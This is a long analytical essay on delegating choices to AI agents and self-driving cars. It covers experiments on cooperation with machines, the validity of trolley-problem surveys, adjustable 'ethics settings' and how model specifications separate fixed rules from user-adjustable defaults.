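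When participants didn't know where the money went, they tended to believe whatever suited them. Of those who had just played without knowing, 42% said that nobody received the machine's earnings, compared with 18% of a separate group that read the same instructions but didn't play. People who deal with a shopping or negotiating agent often won't know who benefits from it either, so a principal might get better treatment if the agent said plainly that it was spending a particular person's money.

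Von Schenk and colleagues looked at the instructions of 160 earlier experiments on people and machines and found that 132 didn't mention what happened to the machine's earnings. Those 132 experiments probably make people look more selfish than they would be towards an agent that openly acts for someone.

### Exploitation on purpose

A player may defect out of greed or because they expect the other side to defect. In *Exploiting the machine*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) separated these motives by measuring what participants in a Spanish laboratory expected their partner to do. They counted defection as exploitation when the participant expected the partner to cooperate. Participants played prisoner's dilemmas, some once and some over a fixed number of rounds, with other people or with an artificial agent that acted on behalf of a human.

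In the one-shot games, people cooperated about as much with the agent as with a person. In the repeated games, they cooperated less with the agent, and when they expected the other player to cooperate, they were more likely to exploit the agent than a person. This happened even though the agent was acting for someone.

This result is compatible with von Schenk's study because the two made different comparisons. Von Schenk and colleagues found that people are more considerate towards a machine that earns for a human than towards one that earns for nobody. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues compared how people treat an agent acting for a human with how they treat a human, and von Schenk's participants were also less considerate towards such an agent than towards a human. A human beneficiary seems to restore some, but not all, of the concern people show each other.

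The one-shot result fits less well with Dvorak's experiment, where cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma fell by 7 points. Dvorak's participants answered for both kinds of partner, which makes small differences easier to detect and may also create them. An experiment with a separate group for each kind of partner would need about 800 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a 7-point gap. Few laboratory experiments are that large, so the Spanish result doesn't rule out a gap of this size.

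Some evidence suggests that repeated interaction, which could let people learn that an agent is reliable, helps cooperation less with an agent than between people. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 126 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after chatting with it. Cooperation started about as high as between people but didn't rise to nearly 100% the way it did between people. The figures for people came from an earlier experiment with 108 participants, so other differences between the two experiments may have contributed to the gap.

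### Helping without being exploited

Suppose a delegate that always helps plays ten rounds of the helping game with a partner who never helps. The partner earns 30 and the delegate's principal loses 10. Raising the delegate's social weight α doesn't prevent this, because a delegate with any fixed α of at least 1/3 helps in every round, whatever the partner does.

A delegate can instead use tit-for-tat, which helps in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. This program won Robert Axelrod's 1980s tournament of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

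| Partner's behaviour | Delegate always helps | Delegate plays tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Always helps | 20 | 20 |
| Refuses only in the last round | 17 | 17 |
| Always refuses | −10 | −1 |

The figures are the principal's total earnings. Tit-for-tat loses nothing against a cooperative partner and only 1 against a partner who always refuses. It also gives a selfish partner a reason to help. Against a delegate that always helps, refusing every time earns the partner 30, compared with 20 for helping. Against tit-for-tat, refusing every time earns the partner only 3. The partner can earn at most 21, by helping nine times and refusing in the last round.

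A principal who wants to cooperate without being exploited should therefore give the delegate both a social weight and a rule for responding to refusals. The partner also has to know about the rule, or discover it early enough to change its behavior, which may be difficult if people assume that software will keep cooperating whatever they do. In a single encounter there is no earlier move to copy, so the delegate would need another safeguard, such as a contract or a mediator that helps only if both sides have signed up.

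## What surveys and laboratory games can predict about real delegation

Most of the evidence on what people want from their delegates comes from games played for small sums and surveys about imaginary cars. Researchers call the degree to which such results hold elsewhere their external validity. A survey may correctly forecast, for example, that a third of drivers will choose a selfish setting without identifying which drivers will. The overall share may be enough for a regulator, but a company that sets up each customer's agent from a questionnaire needs answers that predict what that customer would do.

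### Shocks to mice and to people

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, gave 192 students in Ghent a decision that seemed real. Each student entered a room with five mice in one cage and a single mouse in another. An experimenter said that in 20 seconds the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to shock the single mouse instead. No mouse was actually shocked. Another 83 students only read a description of the scene and said what they would do.

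Of the students in the room, 16% let the five mice take the shock, compared with 34% of those who imagined the choice. The hypothetical answers therefore correctly predicted what the majority would do, but overestimated the share who would let the five mice be shocked by 18 percentage points. On average, students in the room put the chance that no shock would come at 55%, so many of them partly suspected a trick. Most still felt very uncomfortable, and the results didn't change when the researchers left out the most sceptical students.

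The researchers also tested whether individuals' answers predicted their actions. All the students had rated how appropriate it was to sacrifice one person to save several in ten imagined dilemmas. These ratings predicted what students said they would do about the imagined mice (odds ratio 2.14, where 1 means no link), but the link with what students did in the room was weaker and not statistically significant (1.35).

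Evans and Brandt (2019) objected that this doesn't show that the two links differ. The published figures support their objection, since the 95% interval around 1.35 runs from about 0.7 to 2.7, which includes 2.14. In their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted that the study was too small to settle the question. Timing may also have mattered, because students in the room had rated the dilemmas a week or two before, while the others apparently did everything in one sitting, which makes it easier to be consistent.

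In later work, hypothetical answers predicted real behavior somewhat better. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants decided whether two people or a third person would get a real, painful electric shock. According to the abstract, their answers to imagined dilemmas "moderately" predicted their choices, though Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*.

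*Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) retested 301 people who had answered life-and-death dilemmas four or five years earlier. In the new task, a trolley threatened other participants' real $1 bonuses. People who had minimised deaths in the old survey were more likely to minimise lost bonuses. Predicting anything after four years is impressive for a questionnaire, but there was little variation to predict, because about 87% of participants always saved the larger number of bonuses when both tracks had some.

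Participants in the shock experiment chose twice, and about a third switched the second time, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. The usual questions miss this motive. A delegate that applies the same rule every day would put the burden on the same person every day. Changing its social weight α wouldn't help, because α applies only to the payoffs of the current choice, which don't reflect who suffered last time.

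Virtual reality makes a dilemma more vivid without harming anyone. Bostyn and colleagues cite experiments in which more people sacrificed one person to save several in a virtual scene than in a written one, a difference in the same direction as in the mouse study. But they note that no research had established that realism causes the difference. A simulated drive would also be limited as evidence about delegates, because someone who swerves a virtual car is acting directly, and people who program a car in advance may choose differently.

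### When the chooser has something to lose

None of these real choices put the person deciding at risk. Dickinson's decision-makers kept their own $1 whatever they chose, and no participant in Ghent risked a shock. The car surveys asked about a harder case, a car that might kill its owner.

Bostyn and colleagues mention one experiment, by FeldmanHall and colleagues, in which the chooser did have a stake. It found that people were more willing to harm others for money when the money and the harm were real than when they imagined the same choice.

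Hypothetical questions may therefore understate both people's willingness to sacrifice one stranger for five and their willingness to let strangers suffer for their own benefit. If both errors carry over to cars, the gap in the 2016 purchase surveys could be wider when people actually buy a car. This is a guess from studies that used mice and small payments, and buying a car involves many other considerations.

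Making a study more realistic can also change the choice participants face. *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* describes experiments by Gold and colleagues in which participants' choices determined real donations. They could take a meal from one child in a Ugandan orphanage to save meals for five others. More people acted in this case than said they would act in a standard trolley case. But one case involved hungry children and the other involved men on a railway track, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the donations being real.

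### Whether trolley cases resemble driving

Another objection is that drivers almost never face such choices. The written cases offer only two options, each with a certain outcome, and rule out braking. A real car can usually slow down, and its information about what is ahead is uncertain.

*The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* also warns that extreme and unfamiliar cases may prompt ways of thinking that people don't use in everyday moral judgements. If so, we can learn little from a person's answer about a doomed passenger about how much room they want their car to leave a cyclist. This would also apply to answers from the Moral Machine, an online game that made people choose which of two groups a car should kill.

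Bonnefon and colleagues anticipated the objection that such dilemmas are rare. They argued that even unlikely events will happen once there are millions of self-driving cars. If each car faced such a dilemma once in 10,000 years of driving, a fleet of ten million would face a thousand a year. They also argued that programmers need a rule for these cases even if they never occur. The second argument is weaker, because "brake hard and stay in lane" is also a rule, and a company could adopt it without surveying anyone about trolley problems.

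A better reply is that ordinary driving also distributes risk. Suppose keeping slightly further from oncoming traffic lowers a passenger's yearly risk of death by one in a million, but raises the total risk to cyclists on the other side by three in a million. A car moves over if its α is below 1/3 and stays put if its α is higher. This is the same trade-off as in the crash scenes, but spread over many trips on which nobody dies.

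It makes sense to ask people how a car should distribute risk, but their answers to trolley cases may be a poor guide to programming it. Some evidence suggests that these judgements carry over to other harms, since Gold and colleagues found the usual pattern of answers when the harm was a lost job or damaged property instead of a death. However, de Melo's participants programmed their cars differently when the risk of injury was 10% than when it was 90%, and lane position involves risks thousands of times smaller than either. A survey about lane position and following distance would be more useful than one about trolley cases.

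### From games to ordinary generosity

*On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015) tested whether people who are generous in laboratory games are also generous outside them. Participants came to a London laboratory on three days of one week. On the first day, they reported how often they had done 20 kinds of good deed, such as helping a stranger with their bags. On the second, they played seven games for money, including the dictator and ultimatum games and a four-player public goods game. On the third, they did an unrelated task, and on their way out they faced one of five staged situations in which they could give money or help someone.

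The games did not explain well what people did as they left or the good deeds they reported. Of 26 earlier studies that Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez sort by result, seven found a significant link between a game and a behaviour in the field, five found none and 14 had mixed results. Journals tend to favour positive findings, so the true record is probably worse.

One staged encounter is a poor measure of anyone's character, because even a generous person may not stop to help when late for a train. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error*, tracked people's good deeds for 14 days and had them play three games on seven occasions. Behavior in the games correlated only weakly with any single deed, but the correlation rose substantially as the researchers combined more deeds and more rounds of play.

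A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the true correlation between generosity in games and in daily life is 0.5, the correlation between two plays of the same game is 0.3, and the correlation between one day's deeds and another's is 0.1.

1. With one game and one day, the expected correlation is 0.5 × √(0.3 × 0.1), or about 0.09. Most studies would miss it.
2. Averaging seven plays raises the reliability of the game score from 0.3 to 0.75, by the standard formula for combining repeated measures. Averaging 14 days raises the reliability of the deeds from 0.1 to 0.61.
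3. The expected correlation is then 0.5 × √(0.75 × 0.61), or about 0.34.

Even then, the game would explain only about 11% of the differences between people. With perfect measurement it would explain 25%, because the underlying correlation in this example is 0.5.

A person who delegates makes one choice when setting up the agent, and the agent repeats it hundreds of times. If the person was tired or distracted when making that choice, the effect does not average out as it would if they made each choice themselves. A designer who wants an agent to reflect its user's usual behaviour should therefore ask the user more than once.

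None of this directly refutes the programming experiments. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez tested whether games identify generous people, while de Melo's team tested whether programming a car raises a group's average cooperation. A game that fails to identify generous people could still accurately show the effect of programming. That effect needs its own test outside the laboratory, because a correlation between games and good deeds doesn't measure it.

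A simulation that uses language models in place of people could come close to people's average behaviour while missing the minority who would program an unusually selfish delegate. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, had language models replay a large prisoner's dilemma experiment in which each person played with their neighbours in a network. On a regular grid, people cooperated in 37% of rounds on average and the best-matching model in 29%, but the standard deviation between individuals was 17 percentage points among people and only 7 among the model's agents. The agents also responded differently than people did to their neighbours' previous choices.

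### What changes outside the laboratory

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez repeat the reasons Levitt and List gave in 2007 for why behavior in laboratory games may not carry over to real life. For example, experimenters are watching, and the choices are artificially narrow. Delegating to a real agent differs from these games in other ways too.

- Larger stakes should make agents more selfish in some cases and leave them unchanged in others. If helping costs £1,000 and gives someone else £3,000, the threshold for α is still 1/3. But discomfort about asking for something dishonest probably doesn't grow in proportion to the money. Someone who wouldn't write a false rule to gain 25 cents might write it to gain $2,500.
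- Repeated use lets people learn what pays, which favours selfish agents among strangers and can favour agents that return help among people who meet again.
- Owners who can revise an agent are less bound by their plans but can repair near misses, so groups should reach shared targets more often and perhaps cooperate slightly less elsewhere.
- Defaults written by a company probably matter more than anything a laboratory measures, because many users will never change them. A company earns its money from the user and has little reason to look after bystanders, which points towards selfish defaults. Fear of lawsuits and regulators points the other way, and Tesla's default profile is its slowest.
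- Unseen victims should make selfishness easier. The evidence is weaker than one might expect, since physical distance had no significant effect on who got the shock in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*. There, however, participants were choosing between two sets of victims and had nothing to gain themselves.
- Competition among sellers should push agents towards whatever customers can see. That is usually the price or the journey time, so agents would become more selfish. Erlei's market shows that competition can reward considerate agents instead if customers can see each agent's objective.

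Nobody can add up these effects, because their sizes are unknown. But more of them would make agents selfish than cooperative, so the finding that programming an agent makes people more cooperative is less likely to hold outside the laboratory than the finding that vague instructions make people less honest.

### What people do with agents of their own

Among the experiments with instructed agents, Anthropic's Project Deal came closest to ordinary life, because employees let agents trade their real belongings. But it is weak evidence about how the public would instruct a shopping or negotiating agent. The employees worked for the company that made the agents, and they were selling to colleagues, which may have made them gentler than they would be with strangers.

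The share of Tesla drivers who pick each speed profile would be real field data, but it would be hard to interpret. If most cars ran on Sloth, their owners might prefer it or might never have opened the menu. And because the car keeps the last setting, a driver who chose Mad Max once when running late could still be using it months later. Drivers who switch back and forth would be the most informative, because their choices would show which trips make them less considerate.

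To learn whether passengers think about the ethics of robotaxis, a company could count how often they raise the subject unprompted, or offer some of them a page on how the car distributes risk and see who opens it. Ride counts can't be used to measure this, because both passengers who approve of how the car treats pedestrians and passengers who have never thought about it take rides. Surveys about crash dilemmas can't be used either, because the questions themselves make people think about the subject.

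### A test in shared car parks

The main doubt is whether the differences between direct play and delegation persist when people use their agents in daily life. Apartment buildings where residents charge electric cars would be a good place to test this. Suppose charging in the early evening is worth £1 a night to a resident but adds £3 to a bill that 20 households split equally. A resident who charges early pays 15p of the £3 and gains 85p overall, while the neighbours lose £2.85 between them. If everyone charges early, each household ends up £2 worse off than if nobody did. A resident would wait if the weight they put on their neighbours' money relative to their own (α) were about 0.3 or more.

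Researchers would randomly assign whole buildings to one of four arrangements for three months:

1. Residents decide every evening in an app.
2. Residents set a timetable in advance, and a plain timer follows it.
3. Residents instruct a language-model agent in their own words, and the agent charges early unless told otherwise.
4. Residents have the same agent, but it charges late unless told otherwise.

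Comparing the first two arrangements would show the effect of deciding in advance. Comparing the timer with the agents would show the effect of giving instructions in words, and comparing the agents with each other would show the effect of the default. Residents could change their settings at any time, and the researchers would record when they did.

Buildings have to be the unit of analysis because neighbours share a bill, so their choices are not independent. The same problem left the collective-risk experiments with so few independent results. If the share of early charging varies between similar buildings with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, 40 buildings per arrangement would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6 points. The four arrangements would therefore need 160 buildings, which is expensive but feasible for a large landlord or an electricity company.

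Before the start, every resident would say how they wanted their own car and their neighbours' cars to charge, and would play a few games on several days. Three months of charging records would show how well the answers and the games predict what each household does. If the agents mostly follow their defaults whatever residents said, a survey of residents would poorly predict how the agents behave, even if every answer was sincere.

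## Letting users set how selfish their agent is

When people disagree about how much an agent should do for strangers, one answer is to give each user an ethics setting, which controls how much weight their agent gives to others. Philosophers and lawyers have mostly discussed such settings for self-driving cars in unavoidable crashes. They disagree about whether users should have this choice and what would happen if they all did.

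### The tunnel and the hospital

The philosopher Jason Millar argued for owner choice in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). In his example, a self-driving car is approaching a narrow tunnel on a single-lane mountain road when a child runs out, trips and blocks the entrance. The car can either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger.

Millar thinks this problem has no right answer and is, for the passenger, an end-of-life decision. Hospitals leave such decisions to patients, who may refuse chemotherapy or resuscitation. By the same standard, a carmaker that decides for its passengers is being paternalistic. In IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015), Millar describes the car as a moral proxy for whoever chose its settings. If Google's engineers programmed it to protect the passenger, it would be acting for Google, even if the passenger felt obliged to risk his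 own life for a child.

Millar wants cars to ask users about only some decisions. He wants designers to apply a test similar to the one in medicine, where doctors seek consent only when a treatment is serious enough. According to a commentary from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, he also accepts that some programs should be off limits.

The comparison with medicine is incomplete because a patient who refuses chemotherapy risks only their own life, while a passenger who chooses self-protection also decides what happens to the child. Millar argues that the passenger has a better claim to decide than Google because the passenger's life is at stake. But the child's life is at stake too. His argument is a reason not to leave the decision to the manufacturer, but it doesn't show that the passenger should make it alone.

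Lin (2014), in *Here's a Terrible Idea*, cites a survey in which 44% of respondents preferred a personal ethics setting and only 12% wanted the manufacturer to decide. He nevertheless opposes such a setting. It would not stop a victim from suing the manufacturer for writing a program that made her a target and for letting the owner run it, though a manufacturer might hope it would. To make this obvious, Lin imagines settings that save rich people over poor people or men over women.

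Owners would also take on more responsibility than they may realise. Someone who picks a setting months before a crash can foresee whom the car will hit, whereas a driver who jerks the wheel to save himself has hardly made a decision. Lin compares this difference in premeditation to the difference between murder and manslaughter.

### The ethical knob

*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) describes how such a control, a knob with three positions, could work and how the law might treat it.

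| Setting | One passenger against one pedestrian | One passenger against several pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Altruist | The passenger dies | The passenger dies |
| Impartial | A preset default or a random choice decides | The passenger dies |
| Egoist | The pedestrian dies | The pedestrians die |

If the passenger is in no danger, the knob has no effect and the car minimises deaths. The owner could turn it before each trip, for example when a child is on board.

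Their legal argument for the knob depends on who is in danger. Many legal systems excuse people who harm others to escape a serious threat to themselves, a defence called the state of necessity. A driver who stays on course and kills several pedestrians to save his own life may have this defence. A programmer faces no such threat, and Contissa and colleagues think no jurisdiction would let a programmer design a car to kill many people instead of one. With the knob, the person whose life is at stake makes the choice. The same selfish program could then be excusable if the passenger selected it and unlawful if the manufacturer did.

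They therefore judge premeditation less harshly than Lin does. They think the necessity defence could protect an owner from criminal punishment even though the owner chose the setting in advance, because the owner had anticipated a danger to their own life. The owner might still have to pay compensation, and selfish settings should mean higher insurance premiums.

The outcome of a crash is rarely certain, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a continuous knob. The owner gives the passenger's life a weight x between 0 and 1, and a third party's life gets 1 − x. The car multiplies each weight by that person's probability of death and takes the option with the lower result. Suppose swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger and going straight has a 90% chance of killing a pedestrian. At x = 0.6, swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and going straight scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car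 swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 70%, going straight would score 0.28 and the car would choose it, although an impartial car (x = 0.5) would still swerve.

The knob is another way of choosing the social weight α, since α = (1 − x)/x. The impartial setting, x = 0.5, gives α = 1, and x = 0.6 gives α = 2/3. The helping game's threshold of α = 1/3 corresponds to x = 0.75, so an agent would refuse to help if its owner turned the knob any further towards egoism.

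At the extreme, an owner could set their car to value their own life 99 times as much as a stranger's. The car would then kill a pedestrian to spare its passenger a 2% risk of death. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the necessity defence would cover this and want regulators or courts to decide how selfish a setting may be. They agree with Lin that a manufacturer should be liable if its cars let owners choose an illegal setting.

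### The argument for one mandatory setting

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that owners shouldn't have the choice at all. Pan (2022) outlines their argument in *Autonomous cars*, a set of student slides on their paper.

1. Anyone in traffic may be in the car that makes the choice or among the people it sacrifices.
2. Even if everyone else's car minimises harm, an owner is safer in a car that puts its owner first.
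3. Owners who can choose will therefore choose the selfish setting.
4. When they all do, more people die and each person's own risk goes up.
5. A mandatory setting that minimises harm is therefore in everyone's interest, including that of the people it may sacrifice.

In Pan's example, three people are travelling in two cars. One person dies under the mandatory setting, and an average of 1.5 die under selfish settings. These figures fit a crash in which one car carries two people, everyone in one of the cars must die, and either car's setting is equally likely to determine which. If each person is also equally likely to be the one travelling alone, their chances of dying in such a crash are as follows.

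| | Other cars minimise deaths | Other cars protect their occupants |
|---|---|---|
| Own car minimises deaths | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Own car protects its occupants | 1/6 | 1/2 |

The selfish setting lowers its owner's risk by 1/6 whatever the others choose, but if everyone chooses it, each person's risk rises from 1/3 to 1/2. So the second and fourth steps hold in this example, and the example has the same structure as the helping game.

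The fifth step assumes that people are equally likely to end up in each position. Someone who always travels alone dies in all of these crashes under the mandatory setting, but in only half of them if all cars are selfish. That person has a selfish reason to oppose the rule, and most cars carry only their driver. (When two lone drivers crash into each other, the count of lives favours neither.) The rule is in everyone's interest only if most lone drivers expect to spend enough time as passengers in fuller cars, or as pedestrians.

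The third step is a prediction about behaviour, and the evidence is mixed. Owners who put some weight on strangers' lives may not choose selfishly, and 46% of Takaguchi's British participants said they would buy the casualty-minimising car. In a representative German survey, Krügel showed people interactive pictures of ordinary traffic situations and measured which manoeuvres they wanted self-driving cars to make. Participants were willing to accept some risk to benefit other road users, which suggests the conflict may be milder when nobody's death is certain. These answers are still hypothetical, and participants could be generous without facing any consequences.

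If 46% of owners in the helping game chose an agent that helps and the rest chose one that refuses, the helpful agents would earn 3 × 0.46 − 1 = 0.38 on average and the selfish ones 1.38. The overall average would be 0.92, less than half of the 2 that everyone would get if all agents helped.

### Hidden settings and visible ones

If owners care only about their own return, a race to selfish settings can also start when every agent helps. Suppose a large number of agents meet at random to play the helping game, a share k of them help, and nobody can see anyone else's setting. A helpful agent earns 3k − 1 on average and a selfish one earns 3k.

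| Share of agents that help | A helpful agent earns | A selfish agent earns |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all | 2 | 3 |
| Half | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Almost none | −1 | 0 |

An owner who lowers α below 1/3 gains 1 no matter how many others have already switched, and the people their agent meets each lose 3. The first owners to switch get 3, so the selfish setting looks very successful at first. Later switchers are mostly limiting their losses. Once everyone has switched, they all earn 0, and anyone who switches back alone drops to −1.

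In this game, lowering α from 0.4 to 0.3 has the same effect as lowering it to 0, so an owner could do just as much damage with an adjustment that feels small.

The race can stop if agents can read each other's settings. Suppose a third kind of agent, called conditional, helps agents set to helpful or conditional and refuses to help selfish ones. Two conditional agents earn 2 each. An owner who switches to the selfish setting against a conditional agent earns 0, so the owner now loses 2 by switching instead of gaining 1.

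This protection is weaker when some agents help everyone, because selfish agents can exploit them. If c is the share of conditional agents and u is the share that always help, a conditional agent earns 2(c + u) on average and a selfish one earns 3u. The conditional setting does better when u is less than 2c, that is, when more than a third of the agents willing to help are conditional. An owner who wants other people's agents to cooperate may do more good with a conditional setting than with one that always helps.

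The mediators that Tewolde and colleagues tested work similarly, because they act for a player according to who else has signed up. The researchers also simulated populations of language models in which strategies that earned more became more common. With mediators and the other mechanisms they tested, this selection made cooperation more frequent, the opposite of what happened in the race above.

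Economists study such effects as strategic delegation. Thomas Schelling pointed out that a negotiator can gain by sending an agent who has no authority to give way, provided the other side knows it. In the 1980s, Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd showed that the owner of a firm can earn more by paying its manager for something other than profit, such as sales. A rival that knows about the contract expects the manager to sell aggressively and cuts back its own production. If the rival can't see the contract, it can't react to it.

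Making settings visible can also reward selfishness. In the car sale with firm and soft agents, suppose the seller's agent is visibly set to demand $3,000 of the $4,000 gain. The buyer should accept the remaining $1,000 rather than get nothing, so the seller earns $3,000 instead of the $2,000 from an even split. If both sides commit to firm agents before seeing the other's choice, they get nothing. A car that other drivers recognise as one that will not yield might gain in the same way when lanes merge. Publishing settings therefore helps when others can respond to selfishness by withholding help, as in the helping game, but can do harm when their best response is to give way, as in the car sale.

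It also does little for people without agents. For example, a pedestrian who learns that an approaching car is on its egoist setting can't respond by withholding help from the owner, because the pedestrian has none to give.

### Defaults, sellers and insurance

A race toward selfish settings can happen only if owners change their settings, and many may never do so. Countries that treat people as organ donors unless they opt out tend to have far more registered donors than countries where people must sign up. The comparison is imperfect because a living person gains nothing by leaving the donor register, whereas a selfish setting benefits its owner. No one seems to have published how many owners change settings that affect strangers, such as Tesla's speed profiles.

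Suppose only 10% of owners ever change the setting. The average payoff in the helping game is 1.8 if the default agent helps and those owners all switch to selfish, and 0.2 if the default agent refuses and they all switch to helpful. Whoever chooses the default therefore largely determines the average payoff. *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* (2022) uses research on choice architecture, or how the presentation of options affects what people choose, to argue for a hybrid of personal and mandatory settings.

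Sellers are unlikely to choose the default with strangers in mind. Contissa and colleagues expect manufacturers who fix the setting themselves to favour passengers, because passengers decide which car to buy or rent. In Erlei's market, experts whose agents were considerate to customers attracted more of them. That result is a poor guide to cars, because a considerate car benefits pedestrians, who don't pay for it.

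An adjustable setting changes this competition but doesn't end it. A carmaker can ship its cars with the setting on impartial and tell critics that owners are responsible for any change, while advertising to buyers how far they can shift it in their own favor. This is speculation, and fear of lawsuits might deter companies from doing it.

Liability could also discourage owners from choosing a selfish setting, if they expect to pay for enough of the harm. Suppose the setting gains its owner 1 and costs a stranger 3, and the owner expects to pay a share f of the stranger's loss through damages or a higher insurance premium. The owner's net gain is then 1 − 3f, which falls to zero when f reaches 1/3. Making a selfish owner pay a third of the loss has the same effect on this choice as making that owner care about strangers a third as much as about themselves.

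For this to work, the insurer has to know the setting. If it charges every owner the same premium, an owner's choice has almost no effect on what they pay. Courts also handle crashes better than small risks. A car that keeps a little too close to cyclists on thousands of trips may raise their chance of death by a few in a million, and no cyclist could prove that the setting was to blame. The expected share f would then be close to zero.

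Erlei and Meub's market simulation can't show whether liability deters experts, because they didn't have the option of leaving a problem unsolved and paying damages. A test of deterrence would give experts that option and vary the damages.

### A minimum instead of a single setting

*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that cars should have neither personal nor mandatory ethics settings. That might work for crash dilemmas, where a car could simply brake. It is hard to see how it would work in ordinary traffic, because Krügel notes that self-driving cars distribute risk there either explicitly or implicitly.

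A better compromise may be a personal setting with a minimum. In the helping game, requiring every agent to have an α of at least 1/3 would make every agent help. Owners could still choose a higher α, so Millar's elderly driver who would always sacrifice herself for a child could choose that. Lone drivers would have less to object to than under a fully impartial rule, since they could still favour themselves somewhat.

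The limit is hard to set because the threshold rises with how much the owner loses by helping. A limit of 1/3 lets owners refuse to help whenever they would lose more than a third of what the other person would gain. Raising the limit prevents more waste but leaves owners less freedom. Who could lawfully set such a limit is a separate question.

### What users of AI assistants can change

Developers of language models already combine fixed rules with adjustable ones, though they write them in words. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (version of 27 October 2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. It contains root-level rules, which users can't change, and defaults that users or developers can override. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the fixed rules are relatively few and mostly prohibit things. For example, a model should refuse to help make a bomb whatever the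 user says. Its default is also to avoid abuse, but it should generally comply if a user asks to be mocked.

In these two examples, users have more freedom to accept harm to themselves than to impose it on others. A user who asks for mockery is its target, while a bomb would probably hurt other people. However, OpenAI ranks its instructions by authority, not by who could get hurt.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, uses the word "principals" for the parties whose instructions Claude should weigh. According to The Decoder, these include Anthropic, the companies that build products on Claude, and the users. Claude should also treat users as adults who can decide what is good for them. That is a reason to defer to users about their own lives, but it has no obvious bearing on what they may do to strangers. Someone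 on the other side of a negotiation isn't one of the agent's principals, so the agent has no duty to follow that person's instructions, though whether it should care about that person's interests is a separate question.

Most social dilemmas fall between the bomb and the mockery. Bargaining hard over a used car is legal and does little harm, and a rule about bombs doesn't settle whether an agent should bluff. In such cases a user's wording acts as an ethics setting, but the user can't see which level it selects. When Erlei and Meub gave GPT-5.1 no goal, its behaviour was already near the selfish end of the range. But they called the two sides only "Player A" and "Player B", and the model might have treated someone described as a patient or car owner better than a player in an abstract game.

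Tewolde and colleagues point out that prompts for considerate behaviour depend on users or developers who want it. The other side also normally cannot see the prompt, so most assistants are in the version of the helping game where selfish settings spread. If a developer published a rule and applied it to every user, strangers could rely on it. But the rule would not cover other companies' agents. A user who wanted a more ruthless agent could switch, and developers would then face the same race as the owners.

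## Momentary choices, considered intentions and the agent's objective

Suppose a woman refuses to help when she plays the helping game directly, but programs an agent that helps. The programming experiments suggest that such people exist, although none tested the same person both ways. A developer could train her next agent on either set of choices. An agent trained on her direct play would refuse to help, while one trained on her programming would help. Over 100 encounters with the helping agent, she would lose 100 and strangers would gain 300.

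A considered intention is what a person endorses after reflection, rather than what they choose in the moment. People can program an agent carelessly, so a program isn't always a considered intention. But writing one requires them to decide what the agent should do in situations they haven't faced yet, and the program is the closest thing to a considered intention that these experiments recorded.

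### Why behaviour can mislead an agent

Kleinberg et al. (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, imagine a smart pantry that learns what to order from what its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos and so has only ever bought a few small bags. Because the owner finishes every bag, the pantry orders bigger ones. It correctly predicts what the owner will eat, but the owner ends up eating more Doritos than they want to.

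They call this an inversion problem. The designer wants to know a mental state, such as a preference, and has to infer it from behaviour. More data of the same kind won't help, because it only improves the prediction of behaviour.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) contains a simple model of how far momentary choices and considered intentions can diverge. It describes a person scrolling through posts as two decision-makers, one impulsive and one who thinks ahead. Suppose the one who thinks ahead wants to see four posts on average, gets 2 units of value from each, and gives up 1 unit per post by not doing something else. After each post, impulse carries the person on to the next one with probability p. Once they have had enough, they therefore see p/(1 − p) further posts on average, and they lose 1 unit on each because they get no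 value from it.

| Chance that impulse takes over | Posts seen per visit | Net benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 50% | 5 | 3 |
| 80% | 8 | 0 |
| 90% | 13 | −5 |

If a platform measured success by posts seen, its results would keep improving. Above 80%, a person who foresaw all this would stop visiting.

The small bags of Doritos are a commitment device, and people also use such devices to save money. *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) describes Save More Tomorrow, a programme in which workers discussed retirement saving with an adviser and could commit part of their future pay rises. Of those who met the adviser in the first trial, 28% raised their savings at once, 56% chose to start at their next pay rise and 16% did neither. An algorithm that used only what the 56% were saving at the time would have inferred that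 they didn't want to save more.

In both cases, the person who chooses quickly mainly harms themselves. An audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, which Kleinberg et al. summarise, is closer to a social dilemma. Facebook's Feed ranks friends' posts by how likely the user is to engage with them. In the United States it ranked posts by friends of another race lower, and in India posts by friends of another religion, even after the audit controlled for the user's interest in the content. Yet users said they valued both groups' posts equally. The algorithm that suggests new friends didn't show this bias, and people choose friends more slowly than they engage with posts. So an agent that learns from fast choices may treat other people worse than its user wants.

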